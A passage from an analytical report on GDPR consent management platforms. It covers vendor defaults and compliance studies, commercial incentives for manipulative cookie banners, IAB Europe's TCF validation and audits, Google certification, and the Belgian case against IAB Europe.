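Watching the same sites for eight months could help, because researchers can compare each site before and after it adopts a CMP. This controls for lasting differences between publishers, but not for changes in a publisher's priorities around the time of adoption. A publisher frightened by a fine might install a CMP and delete half its trackers in the same week, and the drop in trackers would look like an effect of the CMP.

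Further evidence suggests that CMPs help but don't bring most sites up to the legal standard. *Measuring Compliance of Consent Revocation on the Web* (2024) found that only 36 (22.7%) of the most popular sites it assessed handled the withdrawal of consent and their cookies lawfully. Compliance was more common on sites with CMPs. But of 251 sites with a CMP and a way to withdraw consent, nearly half either left a "yes" stored in the browser after the visitor withdrew it or had passed the original "yes" to other companies and never told them about the withdrawal.

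A CMP's main job is to keep that record accurate and pass it on, so these failures are harder to blame on a publisher's choice of buttons. The publisher may still have connected the CMP badly. *Privacy Policies and Consent Management Platforms* notes that CMPs are burdensome to install and run, and that they have no standard way to control other companies' services. It found trackers on 76% of sites using Cookiebot and 33% of those using Usercentrics. The difference could come from the products, how they were installed, or the kinds of site that buy each one.

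The 2025 banner counts also allow a rough comparison of design. The twenty CMPs with published results passed on 20% of their sites, against just under 10% for the remaining banners. The gap may overstate the benefit of using these CMPs, because Nouwens and colleagues describe the twenty in one place as the most compliant and in another as the most widely used. Even so, four in five sites using them failed.

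### Who decides how the data is used?

A vendor's share of the legal responsibility depends on whether it is a controller of the data or merely a processor. CMPs have traditionally argued that they are processors because they only provide a technical service. On this view, the publisher controls the configuration, including the choice of purposes and companies, and the CMP displays them and stores the user's answer.

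Santos and colleagues accept that this describes a CMP's basic work. But a company's role under the GDPR depends on what it does, whatever its contract says. Under guidance from EU regulators, a processor may decide practical matters such as which software to use or how to secure the data, but only a controller may decide the "essential means", which include what data to process, how long to process it and who receives it. A company can be a controller for one stage of the processing and a processor for the rest, and it can be a controller without having access to the data.

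On this basis they identify four activities that can make a CMP a controller:

- **Tracking for itself.** The cookie that came with Quantcast's banner served Quantcast's own audience measurement.
- **Sorting trackers.** OneTrust's scanner updated the banner with its own classification of the trackers, without asking the publisher to confirm. The publisher could edit the result afterwards, so the two companies may be joint controllers.
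- **Controlling the list of companies.** When a visitor clicked "Accept" on the banner from CookiePro's free builder, the CMP recorded consent for 631 companies. Who receives data is one of the essential means.
- **Manipulative design.** Nothing about storing consent requires a hidden reject button. A vendor that hides it influences which uses of data visitors will allow.

The first argument is strong because the vendor was collecting data for its own ends. The argument about the list is also persuasive where the publisher cannot edit it, but it is weaker for Quantcast, whose customers could remove companies if they made the effort. Vendors have a partial defence, since the TCF forbids a CMP to favour one advertising company over another unless the publisher asks. That may explain why some vendors include every company by default, but not why they make removal so laborious.

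Manipulative design is the most debatable of the four. Santos and colleagues rely on a ruling about Jehovah's Witnesses, in which the EU's Court of Justice considered who had organised, coordinated and encouraged data collection. A vendor that supplies a manipulative default arguably encourages what follows. But a publisher who could change the design and doesn't has also made a decision, and the researchers say these situations need case-by-case analysis.

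Toth and colleagues, who also worked on the legal paper, cite a CMP's recommendation of a banner for an empty website as another reason to treat the CMP as a controller. This seems too broad a reading of "controller", because a misleading sales pitch does not determine what happens to any visitor's data.

The Court of Justice has since applied similar reasoning to IAB Europe, the trade body that runs the TCF. Nouwens and colleagues explain that the court held IAB Europe to be a joint controller because its standard influenced how other companies processed data. The ruling was about the body that wrote the standard, so it does not settle the legal status of CMPs, but it makes it harder for a company to escape responsibility merely by saying that it supplies the infrastructure.

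Regulators would have some power over CMPs even if every CMP were a processor. A processor must warn its customer about instructions that appear to break the law, so a regulator could ask a vendor why it had said nothing about a missing reject button. For open-source banners, which may be no more than a published script, Nouwens and colleagues suggest regulators could announce that they will treat known bad code as a reason to investigate a site.

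### How far each explanation goes

The strongest evidence against the tools is their default settings. Toth and colleagues saw unequal buttons and very long lists of companies on sites where no publisher had chosen these features, and other vendors' products showed that the long lists were avoidable. Publishers appear most at fault where the product needs work after installation, such as blocking each tracker until the visitor agrees or updating the banner when the site changes. A vendor can make that work easier, but it cannot know every script a publisher will add.

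It is still uncertain how much of the fault lay in the tool and how much in the way websites set it up. Toth and colleagues recorded what vendors supplied, and Nouwens and colleagues recorded what visitors saw, but the two studies were three years apart and covered different sites. A vendor could test how its defaults affect what visitors see by randomly giving some new customers a default banner with an equal reject button and the others one without, then counting how many in each group kept the default. Vendors already sell publishers the same kind of test to use on visitors.

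## Why did the market reward tools that collected more consent?

Publishers choose and pay for CMPs, and a publisher that sells advertising usually earns more from visitors who accept tracking. Visitors depend on the banner to be fair but have no say in which one a site uses. Vendors therefore have a commercial reason to put publishers' wishes first. This is customer capture, in which the wishes of paying customers shape the work of an assessor or compliance vendor at the expense of the people it should protect. A vendor can be captured without corruption, just by building the features that sell and leaving out those that lose sales.

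### What vendors promise

Vendors openly advertise higher consent rates. In *Maximize Ad Revenue With Better Consent Rates*, the French vendor Didomi tells media companies "Higher consent rates. More Ad Revenue." and says one client achieved a 99% consent rate. consentmanager's page for publishers, *Turn higher consent rates into more ad revenue*, claims an average revenue increase of 15–20% without explaining the calculation. Usercentrics' *Monetize with confidence* offers A/B tests to "maximize opt-ins or paid access", where paid access means that visitors pay instead of accepting tracking. OneTrust's *A/B Testing Essential to Improve ROI* reports that the logistics company DHL gained 40% more opt-ins by testing its banners.

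A higher consent rate doesn't prove manipulation. DHL's winning banner displayed its full text, and some visitors may accept more readily when they understand the request. But a test that counts acceptances will favour whichever banner gets more of them, whether it is clear or misleading. Balester's *Optimize Your Consent Banners' Performance with Axeptio's A/B Testing Feature* describes a tool that recommends a winner after comparing two banners' views, interactions, consents, opt-ins and quick exits. None of these measures shows whether visitors understood what they accepted. The consentmanager product goes further and automatically sends more visitors to the better-performing version. A publisher could therefore end up with a manipulative banner without anyone intending to manipulate visitors.

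Didomi also publishes its clients' consent rates in *Optimize consent notice to improve consent rates*. The rate is 90.4% for banners with no refusal option, 74.7% for those with a refuse button, and 56.5% for those with both a refuse button and a closing cross. Didomi warns that these figures do not necessarily reflect good compliance and tells clients to follow the law.

The gaps probably overstate the effect of banner design. The banners ran on different clients' sites, and the rate counts only visitors who made a choice. A visitor who objects to tracking but finds no way to refuse may ignore the banner and not be counted. Even so, a publisher reading the list would see that the banner least likely to be lawful has the highest rate.

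Consent banners can waste visitors' time and mislead them in ways that don't appear on a publisher's dashboard. Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025), in *Designing Consent*, used a browser extension to show randomly chosen banners to Americans as they browsed. Participants spent an average of 7.3 seconds on a neutral banner, and having to open a settings menu increased that time by more than half. About 52% wrongly believed that closing a banner rejected cookies, although most American sites treat it as acceptance. Competition for visitors may discourage irritating banners, but it does much less to discourage deceptive ones, because people who don't realise that a site is tracking them have no reason to leave it.

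### What is a "yes" worth?

Estimates of how much revenue publishers lose without tracking vary widely. *The Economic Value of User Tracking for Publishers* (Laub, Miller and Skiera, 2023) reports that Google found an average loss of 52% when it blocked tracking in its own experiment, and that Britain's competition regulator estimated 70%. Two academic studies estimated losses of 8% and 5.7%, but each examined a single large American publisher, which may have been unusually good at selling advertising without tracking.

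Laub and his co-authors, funded by the European Research Council, instead compared prices across many publishers. Without tracking, the average price of an advertisement was 18% lower on 111 European publishers' sites in 2016 and 23% lower in European mobile apps in 2023. More than nine in ten publishers got lower prices without tracking. Broad news sites lost more than specialist or premium ones.

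Advertisers and advertising platforms also have money at stake. Implement Consulting Group's *Gone in one click* (2026) estimates that letting Europeans accept or refuse tracking once, in their browser, would cost advertisers €40–50 billion a year in revenue. Each further 1% relative fall in consent would cost €600–800 million. Implement Consulting Group discloses that Google commissioned the analysis. The estimate assumes that consent would fall by 60–65%, as tracking did after Apple made apps ask permission, and that advertisers would not adapt. It also holds advertising spending constant at €28 billion, so the loss is in advertisers' sales, not in what publishers receive.

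Media and advertising groups have argued that publishers would lose a third of their advertising revenue under browser-level consent. The commentary *Can we solve the cookie banner problem in the EU*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, calls this estimate exaggerated and puts the gain from targeted advertising at about 4%.

An example shows how these sums could influence a publisher. Suppose a site has one million page views a month and earns €2 more per thousand views when the visitor has consented. The €2 is an assumption, but it is plausible given that Laub and colleagues found that European in-app advertisements in the 2023 data fetched $7.82 per thousand with tracking and $5.86 without. Those prices are per advertisement, so a page with several could gain more.

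Suppose also that removing "reject all" from the first screen raises consent from 55% to 77%, the 22-point effect in the small 2020 experiment. Another 220,000 page views a month then come with consent:

220 thousand views × €2 = €440 a month, or €5,280 a year

If the publisher would pay €50,000 when caught, the design breaks even at a yearly penalty risk of €5,280 ÷ €50,000, or about 10.6%. Below that, it pays to hide the button. The next table changes one assumption at a time:

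| Assumption changed | Extra income a year | Break-even yearly chance of a penalty |
|---|---|---|
| None | €5,280 | 10.6% |
| Consent rises by 9.4 points | €2,256 | 4.5% |
| Consent rises by 50 points | €12,000 | 24% |
| Consent adds €0.50 per thousand views | €1,320 | 2.6% |
| Consent adds €4 per thousand views | €10,560 | 21% |
| The site has 100,000 views a month | €528 | 1.1% |
| The site has 10 million views a month | €52,800 | Over 100% |
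| The penalty is €500,000 | €5,280 | 1.1% |

The 9.4-point case is based on Farronato and colleagues, who found that hiding the reject option reduced rejections by 9.4% in ordinary browsing. It is an upper limit because some of the people who no longer rejected may have closed the banner instead of accepting. The 50-point case comes from *Privacy Policies and Consent Management Platforms*, which had two authors who worked for the CMP vendor illow. Among visitors who answered illow's banners, more than 60% refused when they could do so in one click, while about 90% accepted when refusing took longer.

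Of the factors in the table, traffic matters most because it varies so much between sites. A €50,000 penalty can deter a small site but not one with ten million monthly views, which would earn more than that every year from the design. Fines therefore have to grow with a publisher's size to deter large and small sites equally.

The actual risk of a penalty seems to have been far below 10.6% for most sites. *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance* (Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues, 2026) found 287 European cases about cookies in an online database of decisions. Spain had the most cases, with 74, and €37 million in fines. If those cases arose over six years and all involved the 10,000 most popular Spanish sites, a site's yearly chance of a case was about 0.12%. That is lower than every threshold in the table, and Spain would have needed roughly 86 times as many cases to reach 10.6%.

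This estimate is crude because volunteers maintain the database and may have missed cases, and because regulators don't choose their targets at random. A large company that attracts complaints is much more likely to be targeted than a local news site. The average fine in the Spanish cases was also about €500,000, ten times the amount in the example, but averaged over 10,000 sites, the fines come to only about €617 per site a year. Even if legal fees and bad publicity doubled or tripled that cost, a publisher interested only in money would still hide the button.

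A vendor whose CMP delivered 77% consent could charge the publisher in the example up to €440 a month more than a vendor whose otherwise identical CMP delivered 55%, provided the publisher ignored the legal risk. At €8 per thousand views with consent and €6 without, the higher consent rate would raise the site's advertising income by about 6%, well short of the 15–20% that consentmanager advertises.

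### Can publishers judge what they are buying?

A credence good is a product whose quality the buyer cannot readily judge even after using it. Car repair is an example, because a driver can tell that the car runs again but not whether it needed all the new parts. A publisher can easily judge some qualities of a CMP, such as the consent rate shown on a dashboard and whether the banner has a reject button. But finding out whether that button stops every tracker takes technical skill, and deciding whether the wording makes consent valid takes legal skill.

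Dimova and colleagues, one of whom works for the French data protection regulator, cite earlier interviews in which many site owners did not know which technologies ran on their pages and relied on scans to find out. The CMP vendor usually supplies the scanner, so publishers depend on the company that sold them the product to tell them whether it works.

Big companies get this wrong too. For *The State of Google Consent Mode*, Privado AI scanned the 250 busiest websites in each of California, France and the United Kingdom, and found that 19% of the European sites did not update the consent signal they send to Google after a visitor rejected everything. Privado AI sells such scans, so it benefits from finding faults, but the owners of the busiest sites are also best able to afford a proper check. Axeptio recently scanned about a thousand sites and reports that 60% of the trackers needing consent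 started before the visitor had given it.

Customers may therefore never notice the improvement if a vendor spends money on making refusals work, but they can see the result within weeks if it spends the same money on raising the consent rate.

### Who pays when consent is invalid?

Legal liability could, in theory, correct this. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025) explains that under the GDPR, a company that controls how personal data is used must choose competent suppliers and is in principle liable if a supplier processing data on its behalf breaks the law. A publisher facing that risk ought to insist on a good CMP.

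Publishers can't avoid a bad CMP if they can't recognise one, and the vendor collects its subscription whether the CMP is good or bad. The law places some duties directly on vendors, who can face fines for breaching them, but Dimova and colleagues note that regulators typically act against website owners rather than the CMPs they use.

Vendors know about this division. Usercentrics says that controllers, who in this market are mostly its customers, hold "primary accountability" for having a lawful basis to use data. After a French fine over cookies on *Vanity Fair*'s website, the vendor Sirdata told publishers that they would have to pay whether the breach came from an oversight, a bug or a wrong setting. It recommended its own CMP, which it said blocks partners' scripts until the visitor consents. A fine can therefore bring vendors new customers. It may also encourage them to build better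 blocking tools, though buyers still have to trust that the tools work.

In May 2025 California's privacy regulator fined the clothing retailer Todd Snyder $345,178, partly because the opt-out on its website did not work properly. According to Inside Privacy's *Clothing Retailer Todd Snyder, Inc. Settles CPPA Allegations*, the regulator said the retailer had "deferred to third-party privacy management tools without knowing their limitations". Michael Macko, the regulator's head of enforcement, said, "Using a consent management platform doesn't get you off the hook for compliance" (Privacy Daily's *Menswear Retailer Fine Shows Calif Privacy Agency Looking Beyond Surface Compliance* (2025)). California's law differs from the GDPR, but under it the retailer was likewise responsible for a tool it had not checked.

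Putting the duty on publishers is reasonable because they decide which trackers to install, and a law that excused anyone who bought a CMP would encourage them to buy the cheapest one and ignore the results. But holding only the publisher liable does little to change a vendor's defaults on thousands of other sites.

### Vendors that profit from the data

Some vendors, such as Quantcast, also want consent because they or their owners use the data. In 2021, AdExchanger's *Ad Tech Jockeys For Position In The Quest For Consumer Consent* reported that a growing number of ad-tech firms were building consent tools. Browsers were restricting the cookies these firms used to follow people between sites, so the firms needed another way to reach users and get their permission. Tim Geenen of LiveRamp argued that any company serious about data needs a direct link to consumers. Quantcast had launched a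 service that remembered a person's choices across different publishers' sites, and LiveRamp was testing something similar.

Google has the most complicated position because it sells advertising, offers publishers its own CMP, and certifies competing ones. It requires publishers using its main advertising products to have a certified CMP before they can show personalised advertisements in Europe, and presents its own CMP as a way to reach "revenue and earnings goals". The requirement gives publishers a reason to buy a CMP that is largely unrelated to fear of regulators. Dimova's team found code from Google's consent service on up to 16% of the sites that used a CMP in 2024, although some of those sites may have used only its tool for dealing with ad blockers.

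Other vendors combine the two businesses on a smaller scale. UniConsent's *Consent Management for Digital Publishers* offers to recover lost revenue through "smart consent optimization and integrated monetization solutions". Ad-tech ties may matter across the market, since Zac and Bechtold found them over-represented among the larger CMP providers.

A vendor's interest in the data doesn't reliably predict a bad banner. Quantcast had such an interest, yet it supplied most of the banners that passed the 2020 UK test. It also had to keep publishers and regulators satisfied. Selling only consent software doesn't make a vendor neutral either, because its customers still want more users to consent.

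Someone has to pay for the servers and support behind a free plan. A vendor can treat the plan as advertising for its paid ones. Axeptio, for example, reserves A/B testing for its Enterprise and Agency plans, so customers who pay more get better tools for raising consent rates. An advertising company can recover the cost from the advertising that consent makes possible, or from data, as Quantcast could with its tracking cookie. Volunteers maintain some open-source banners, which avoids both conflicts of interest but leaves nobody with a strong duty to keep the code up to date.

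### Capture without a powerful client

Customer capture can come from one important client. The vendor consentmanager says that the publisher network Mediavine moved 17,000 publishers to its product within weeks, and that more than 100,000 websites use the product. If that total includes Mediavine's publishers, they make up as much as a sixth of it. A client that size could ask for a less prominent reject button and expect the vendor to consider it.

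Most publishers have no such power. Consider a CMP with 20,000 customers who all pay the same fee. Losing one would reduce its revenue by only 0.005%, so it can safely refuse an improper request from any of them. But if most of them would switch to a rival with a higher consent rate, the CMP cannot ignore that preference for long, even if no customer ever threatens to leave. *Measuring the Emergence of Consent Management on the Web* (Hils, Woods and Böhme, 2020) reports that sites did move from one CMP to another.

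These two kinds of capture need different remedies. Limiting how much revenue a vendor may earn from one client would reduce its dependence on a client such as Mediavine, but would not address a preference shared by thousands of small customers. Changing that preference means making invalid consent less profitable for publishers, or giving someone other than the publisher a say in choosing and paying the vendor.

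Customers differ in how much they value extra consent. A public body with no advertising gains little from it, and a bank may worry more about its regulator than about marketing data. An adjustable product lets vendors serve both these customers and publishers that push hard for consent. This may be why the same CMP produces both lawful and unlawful banners, and why vendors have little reason to remove the unlawful settings.

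### Why didn't reputation reward honest vendors?

Publishers want to avoid fines, so a vendor known for lawful banners should be able to win customers from careless rivals. Some vendors try to sell on that basis. Cookie Information's *Consent rate optimization* advises publishers to raise consent "ethically and legally" and argues that good privacy practice builds trust in a brand. But it is still a guide to getting more consent, which suggests that even a vendor appealing to ethics thinks it has to compete on the consent rate.

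Reputation can reward honesty if buyers can recognize good work, if failures become public and can be traced to the vendor, and if penalties cost more than the extra consent is worth. Large companies with privacy lawyers and engineers could recognize good work, but many small publishers could not. Penalties were large enough to worry a few prominent companies, but judging by the Spanish figures, they were too rare to outweigh the value of extra consent for an ordinary site.

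Only some failures were easy to see. Anyone can notice a missing reject button, but detecting tracking after a refusal requires special tools. Bad publicity also tends to fall on the publisher. Both reports of the Californian fine put the retailer in the headline, and a shopper who read them would have had little reason to ask who made the software.

The best evidence that reputation did some good comes from market shares. Dimova and colleagues used web archives to reconstruct banners on 11,364 European sites between 2018 and 2024:

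| CMP | Share of sites with a CMP, 2018 | Share, 2024 | Banners with a reject option, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cookiebot | 10% | 24% | 55% |
| OneTrust | 1% | 20% | 49% |
| Cookies Consent (open source) | 53% | 6% | 13% |

Publishers moved from a free tool that rarely offered a reject option to commercial products that offered it more often. The researchers see this as a sign of greater concern for compliance, or at least for "apparent" compliance. The move could also reflect other advantages of the commercial products, such as scanning and customer support. Careful publishers may have chosen Cookiebot or OneTrust and then added the reject button themselves.

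Vendors also did not need to meet very high standards to gain market share. Almost half of Cookiebot's banners had no reject option, even though the researchers counted options hidden behind a settings menu. Most banners from the two most widely used CMPs failed the stricter test that Nouwens and colleagues used. Reputation may have helped vendors whose banners looked more compliant, but it gave them much less reason to make sure that refusals worked.

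## What did the industry standard and its certificates check?

A publisher that cannot judge a CMP can look for outside approval. IAB Europe, which runs the TCF, tests CMPs before admitting them. Google's certification requirement took effect on 16 January 2024. Both approvals mainly concern whether the CMP records a visitor's choice and passes it on in the agreed form, which it can do correctly even when the visitor did not freely consent.

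### How a click reaches an advertising auction

An ad-tech firm joins the TCF by registering on the Global Vendor List, where "vendor" means a company that wants to use visitors' data, not one that sells CMPs. According to IAB Europe's *TCF Compliance Report 2024*, each firm must declare its identity, the data it collects, how long its cookies last and the legal basis it relies on. The firm also picks its purposes from a standard menu of eleven, which includes creating profiles for personalised advertising and measuring how well advertisements perform. The Global Vendor List had 885 firms at the end of 2024.

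The consent string, which the industry calls a TC String, holds a yes or no for each of these purposes and firms. PPC Land, a trade publication, reports that Google's advertising products are number 755 on the list and Amazon Ads is number 793. If a visitor allows Google but not Amazon, position 755 holds a 1 and position 793 holds a 0.

When the page has space for an advertisement, the publisher's code reads the string and attaches it to a request for bids. An advertising exchange forwards the request to possible bidders, and each bidder's software checks the string for its own number and the purposes it needs. The auction takes less than a fifth of a second. According to AdExchanger's *The TCF, IAB Europe's GDPR Workaround, Got Shot Down By Belgium's DPA*, the string reaches every bidder that even considers the advertisement, and consent affects how much each of them offers.

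None of these bidders sees the banner. They receive a 1 or a 0, and a 1 looks the same whether the visitor chose between two equal buttons or clicked the only button on the screen.

The common format still solved a problem for ad-tech firms, which have no pages of their own where they can ask visitors for consent and would otherwise need different code for every CMP. It also made the industry easier to inspect. Matte and colleagues could find false consent on hundreds of sites in 2020 because the sites all stored consent records in the same way, and the public list lets anyone compare what a firm declares with what it does.

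### Who writes the rules, and who pays?

IAB Europe writes the TCF's policies, and its technical sister organisation, IAB Tech Lab, maintains the specifications. According to IAB Europe's *Report September 2025* (2025), the organisation's members are media, technology and marketing companies and 25 national associations. Those associations have more than 5,000 members of their own, including advertisers, agencies and publishers. Website visitors have no comparable representation in IAB Europe.

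The companies that IAB Europe checks also pay for the checks. According to IAB Europe's *TCF for Publishers*, each ad-tech firm and each CMP pays €1,575 a year, while publishers pay nothing unless they register their own CMP. IAB Europe told participants in *TCF Vendor and CMP annual fee* (2023) that it runs the framework at cost and does not use the fees for its other activities.

At the end of 2025 the TCF had 953 ad-tech firms and 181 CMPs. If all of them paid the full fee, they contributed about €1.8 million:

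(953 + 181) × €1,575 = €1,786,050

One CMP's fee is less than 0.1% of that total, so IAB Europe can afford to suspend any single CMP, but it would find it much harder to adopt a rule that most of its members opposed. A CMP with thousands of small customers is subject to the same kind of capture, but here the capture can affect the standard as well as the product.

### Why large groups gain from sharing consent

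Woods and Böhme (2020), in *The Commodification of Consent*, modelled what happens when companies share the consent that one of them has collected. They had in mind the "global" consent option in Quantcast's CMP. If a publisher chose this option, a visitor's "yes" on its site also counted on every other site that had chosen it. The visitor then saw another banner only if the next site used a firm that the earlier consent did not cover.

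Each company *i* in the model reaches a share *Uᵢ* of all users and gets consent directly from a smaller share, *Cᵢ*. Its consent deficit, *Uᵢ − Cᵢ*, is the share of users it reaches but may not lawfully earn money from. It earns *vᵢ* from each unit of consenting users, so on its own it earns *vᵢCᵢ*. A tracking company has no banner, so its *Cᵢ* is zero and its deficit is *Uᵢ*, the full share of users it reaches.

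When companies form a coalition *S*, each can use the consent collected by the most successful member, up to the limit of the users it reaches:

consent available to company *i* = min(highest *C* in the coalition, *Uᵢ*)

Take two publishers and a tracking company, each earning 1 if everyone consents:

| Company | Users reached | Direct consent | Revenue alone | Revenue with all three sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
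| Publisher A | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Publisher B | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Tracking company | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |

Sharing raises their combined revenue from 1.3 to 2.4. If only publisher A and the tracking company shared, the gain would be 0.5 instead of 1.1. Adding a company never reduces the total in this model, and it helps most when some members collect a lot of consent and others collect little.

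Publisher B gains nothing in the table unless the others pay it. Woods and Böhme show that the company with the most consent could in principle collect all the fees by making a separate deal with each of the others, but competition limits what it can charge. The tracking company could get 0.5 from publisher A, so it would pay publisher B, which offers 0.8, at most the difference of 0.3. If publisher A also reached 0.8, publisher B could charge nothing. Woods and Böhme found no evidence that publishers received such fees. At the time, ad-tech firms paid IAB Europe a flat €1,200 a year, which was very cheap for access to consent from thousands of sites.

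These results depend on strong assumptions, including that users consent at the same rate whoever else is in the coalition and that members don't take business from one another. The first is realistic when almost nobody opens the banner's list of companies. The second is less realistic, because advertisers have limited budgets and may move spending from one site to another whose audience has newly consented. The model also treats users as alike except in how readily they visit a site or consent. It is more useful for explaining who has a reason to join than for predicting anyone's revenue.

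An extension of the model has a more troubling result, and it needs no dark patterns. Suppose visitors make honest mistakes, clicking the wrong answer with probability *ε*, and suppose they are as likely to refuse by mistake as to accept by mistake. A "yes" ends the questions, but after a "no" the next member of the coalition asks again. The chance that someone who never wants to consent has done so after *m* requests is:

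1 − (1 − *ε*)ᵐ

If people who want to refuse accept by mistake 5% of the time, the chance that they have accepted at least once is 5% after one banner, 40% after ten and 64% after twenty. People who refuse by mistake can quickly correct the error by accepting at the next banner. So even if every banner were neutral, the system as a whole could still collect consent that people did not want to give.

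The formula assumes that each mistake is independent of the last, and its worst case depended on consent that carried over between sites. PPC Land's *Belgian court hands IAB Europe a major TCF win* (2026) reports that IAB Europe has since ended that option, so a mistaken click now applies only to one site or a declared group of sites. The formula still applies to a single site that remembers a "yes" but keeps asking after a "no". With weekly requests and a 5% error rate, the chance of unwanted consent within a year would be 93%. The four-month wait that EU governments want after a refusal would allow only three requests a year and cut that chance to 14%.

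### What IAB Europe checks

A new CMP has to pass IAB Europe's validation before it receives an identification number. The provider first tests the CMP with IAB Europe's browser extension, then gives IAB Europe a web address where staff can examine a working banner. IAB Europe's *Policies & Technical Specifications Controls Catalogue* (2025) lists the main checks.

Several of these are valuable to visitors. The string must contain no consent before the visitor acts, and it must change when the visitor's choices change. The first screen must state how many outside companies want data and link to their names. Visitors must be able to withdraw consent as easily as they gave it. The two main buttons must be legible, with matching fonts and a contrast ratio of at least 5 to 1 between text and background.

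But the catalogue requires only two buttons on the first screen, one to accept and one to customise. It tests a "Reject All" button only if the banner has one, by checking that clicking it switches every consent signal off. A CMP can satisfy this part of the checklist with "Accept" and "Manage options", the design that Nouwens and colleagues identified as the most common fault in 2025. The omission is odd because IAB Europe's auditors object to a missing "Reject All" button when a user returns to withdraw consent.

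IAB Europe has a partial excuse. The TCF has to work in many countries, and a few national regulators have not accepted that the first screen always needs a reject button. The TCF's policies also require participants to obey the law wherever it is stricter. The stricter requirement is therefore in the contract but not on the checklist that a CMP has to pass.

The two standards produced very different results even in the TCF's early days. The Drum's *IAB Europe releases consent management platform compliance tool* (2019) reported that 131 of 150 CMPs had passed IAB Europe's checks that November. Only 11.8% of the banners in the UK study, which were collected two months earlier, passed its legal test. The results could both be correct because IAB Europe tested products and the researchers tested banners on live sites, but a publisher would have learned only IAB Europe's result from the compliance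 seal.

IAB Europe's 2024 report states that "Validation is not a guarantee of legal compliance", and that businesses subject to the law remain responsible for obeying it.

### What happens after approval

IAB Europe also audits at least three commercial CMPs a month on live websites. It had about 104 commercial CMPs at the end of 2024, so at that minimum rate each would face an audit roughly once every three years. PPC Land's *TCF enforcement more than doubled in 2025, IAB Europe report shows* (2026) gives the latest results, which can be set beside those in IAB Europe's own report for 2024:

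| Check on live sites | Failed in 2024 | Failed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawing consent is as easy as giving it | 42% | 53% |
| First screen explains the right to withdraw and how to use it | 50% | 44% |
| CMP uses a current list of ad-tech firms | 20% | 14% |

In 2025, 80% of audits also found that the CMP failed to explain how and for how long it stored the consent string. IAB Europe had added a check on this only in August 2024, so some CMPs may not have adapted yet. The withdrawal failures are harder to excuse, because the GDPR has required easy withdrawal since 2018. These CMPs had all passed validation, which suggests that approval of a test page is weak evidence of what visitors will see on real sites.

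IAB Europe deserves credit for publishing these failure rates, but its penalties are mild. A CMP that falsifies consent strings faces immediate suspension for at least four weeks. For other breaches, it gets a warning and ten working days to fix the problem, and it loses nothing if it meets the deadline. IAB Europe opened 40 procedures against CMPs in 2024 and suspended none. In 2025 it opened 51 and suspended one. A CMP could therefore reasonably leave a fault that its customers like in place until an audit finds it.

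Suspension could be a severe penalty if IAB Europe used it more. According to Bdaily (2019), other companies should neither act on a suspended CMP's consent strings nor pass them on. The CMP's customers would then lose much of the benefit of collecting consent. This could make the CMP's product commercially useless within a day, which regulators cannot do, although they can fine the vendor.

### What Google checks

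Google announced its certification scheme in 2023 as an assessment focused on compliance with IAB Europe's standard, the TCF. The scheme therefore builds on that standard rather than on an independent reading of the law.

Google's more powerful check happens each time a page requests an advertisement. PPC Land reports that since early 2026, a string without a properly formatted list of the companies shown to the visitor has resulted in limited advertising or no request at all. Before version 2.3 of the TCF made this list compulsory, a firm could not always tell from the string whether the CMP had shown its name to the visitor.

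Publishers notice such faults quickly because they lose money. PPC Land describes an advertising account whose recorded sales fell by 90% because its banner collected choices but did not transmit them to Google. But when a banner transmits a "yes" that it should not have collected, the publisher gets its usual revenue, the bidder gets its data, and no error code appears. Google's requirement therefore gives the industry a strong reason to fix missing consent but almost no reason to look for false consent.

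### Did the ad-tech firms believe it?

A correctly formatted consent string can misrepresent what the visitor wanted, for example if the banner pushed the visitor into agreeing or somebody changed the record. AdExchanger noted in 2022 that a rogue employee at a CMP or publisher could falsify strings, and that neither IAB Europe nor the bidders could detect it afterwards.

Some of the firms relying on these strings knew how weak they were. Pesch interviewed representatives of seven ad-tech firms in 2020 and 2021 for *Drivers and Obstacles for the Adoption of Consent Management Solutions*. None gave collecting consent through CMPs as a reason for joining the TCF. Four said they had no real choice but to join, because publishers, advertisers or exchanges demanded it. One of these firms benefited little from targeting but had to accept personal data to stay in business.

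Five of the seven saw no legal risk in membership, yet four of those five also thought that the TCF broke the law. One interviewee reconciled these views by explaining that regulators would rather not single out a company for using a widely used standard. Membership could thus protect a firm even if the consent was invalid.

Only one firm systematically reviewed the banners it relied on for consent. It found many unlawful designs but did nothing, because it thought it was too small to influence anyone. Two other firms assumed that everyone else complied, although they had described specific violations earlier in their interviews. Firms also disagreed about what the standard purposes meant, and one admitted to interpreting them in its own favour.

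The interviews show how a standard can survive when its own users doubt it. Each firm needed the string to do business with the others, and none faced consequences for treating it as true. Seven interviews cannot show how common these attitudes were. Most of the firms Pesch approached did not take part, and in the second round she deliberately approached firms whose settings raised legal questions.

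### The case against IAB Europe

Complaints about the TCF reached the Belgian data protection authority in 2019. On 2 February 2022 the authority fined IAB Europe €250,000 and gave the organisation two months to propose a plan for complying with the law. It held that IAB Europe was a controller of the data in the consent strings, not just the author of a technical standard. Hogan Lovells' *EU digital advertising* lists the breaches, which included having no legal basis for processing people's preferences, informing users poorly, and failing to take proper measures to verify that consent signals were valid.

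IAB Europe appealed to the Brussels Market Court, arguing that the string was not personal data and that IAB Europe did not decide how anyone used it. The court referred these questions to the EU's Court of Justice.

The Court of Justice held on 7 March 2024, in case C-604/22, that a string is personal data if someone can reasonably link it to an identifier such as an IP address. Lewis Silkin's *Belgian Market Court upholds €250,000 fine against IAB* (2025) explains that IAB Europe did not need to be able to identify the visitor on its own, because it could ask its members for the missing information. IAB Europe was a joint controller for the recorded preferences, but not automatically for what other companies later did with the visitor's data.

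The Market Court applied this ruling on 14 May 2025. According to the Belgian Data Protection Authority's *The Market Court rules in the IAB Europe case* (2025), the court annulled the 2022 decision for procedural errors but itself confirmed the breaches and the fine. It rejected the authority's view that IAB Europe was also a controller of processing entirely within the auction system.

Both sides claimed victory. IAB Europe's account, in Alliance Digitale's *FAQ APD Decision on IAB Europe and TCF* (2025), emphasised that the court had refused to make IAB Europe responsible for its members' own use of data. Amnesty International's *Brussels court ruling on tracking-based ads a major win* (2025) said the court had found the industry's consent model illegal. The complainants' lawyers, Debusseré and Roex, denied in *Facts about the Brussels Court of Appeal judgement of 14 May 2025* that the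 court had annulled the authority's decision, which is hard to reconcile with the authority's own statement that the court had done so.

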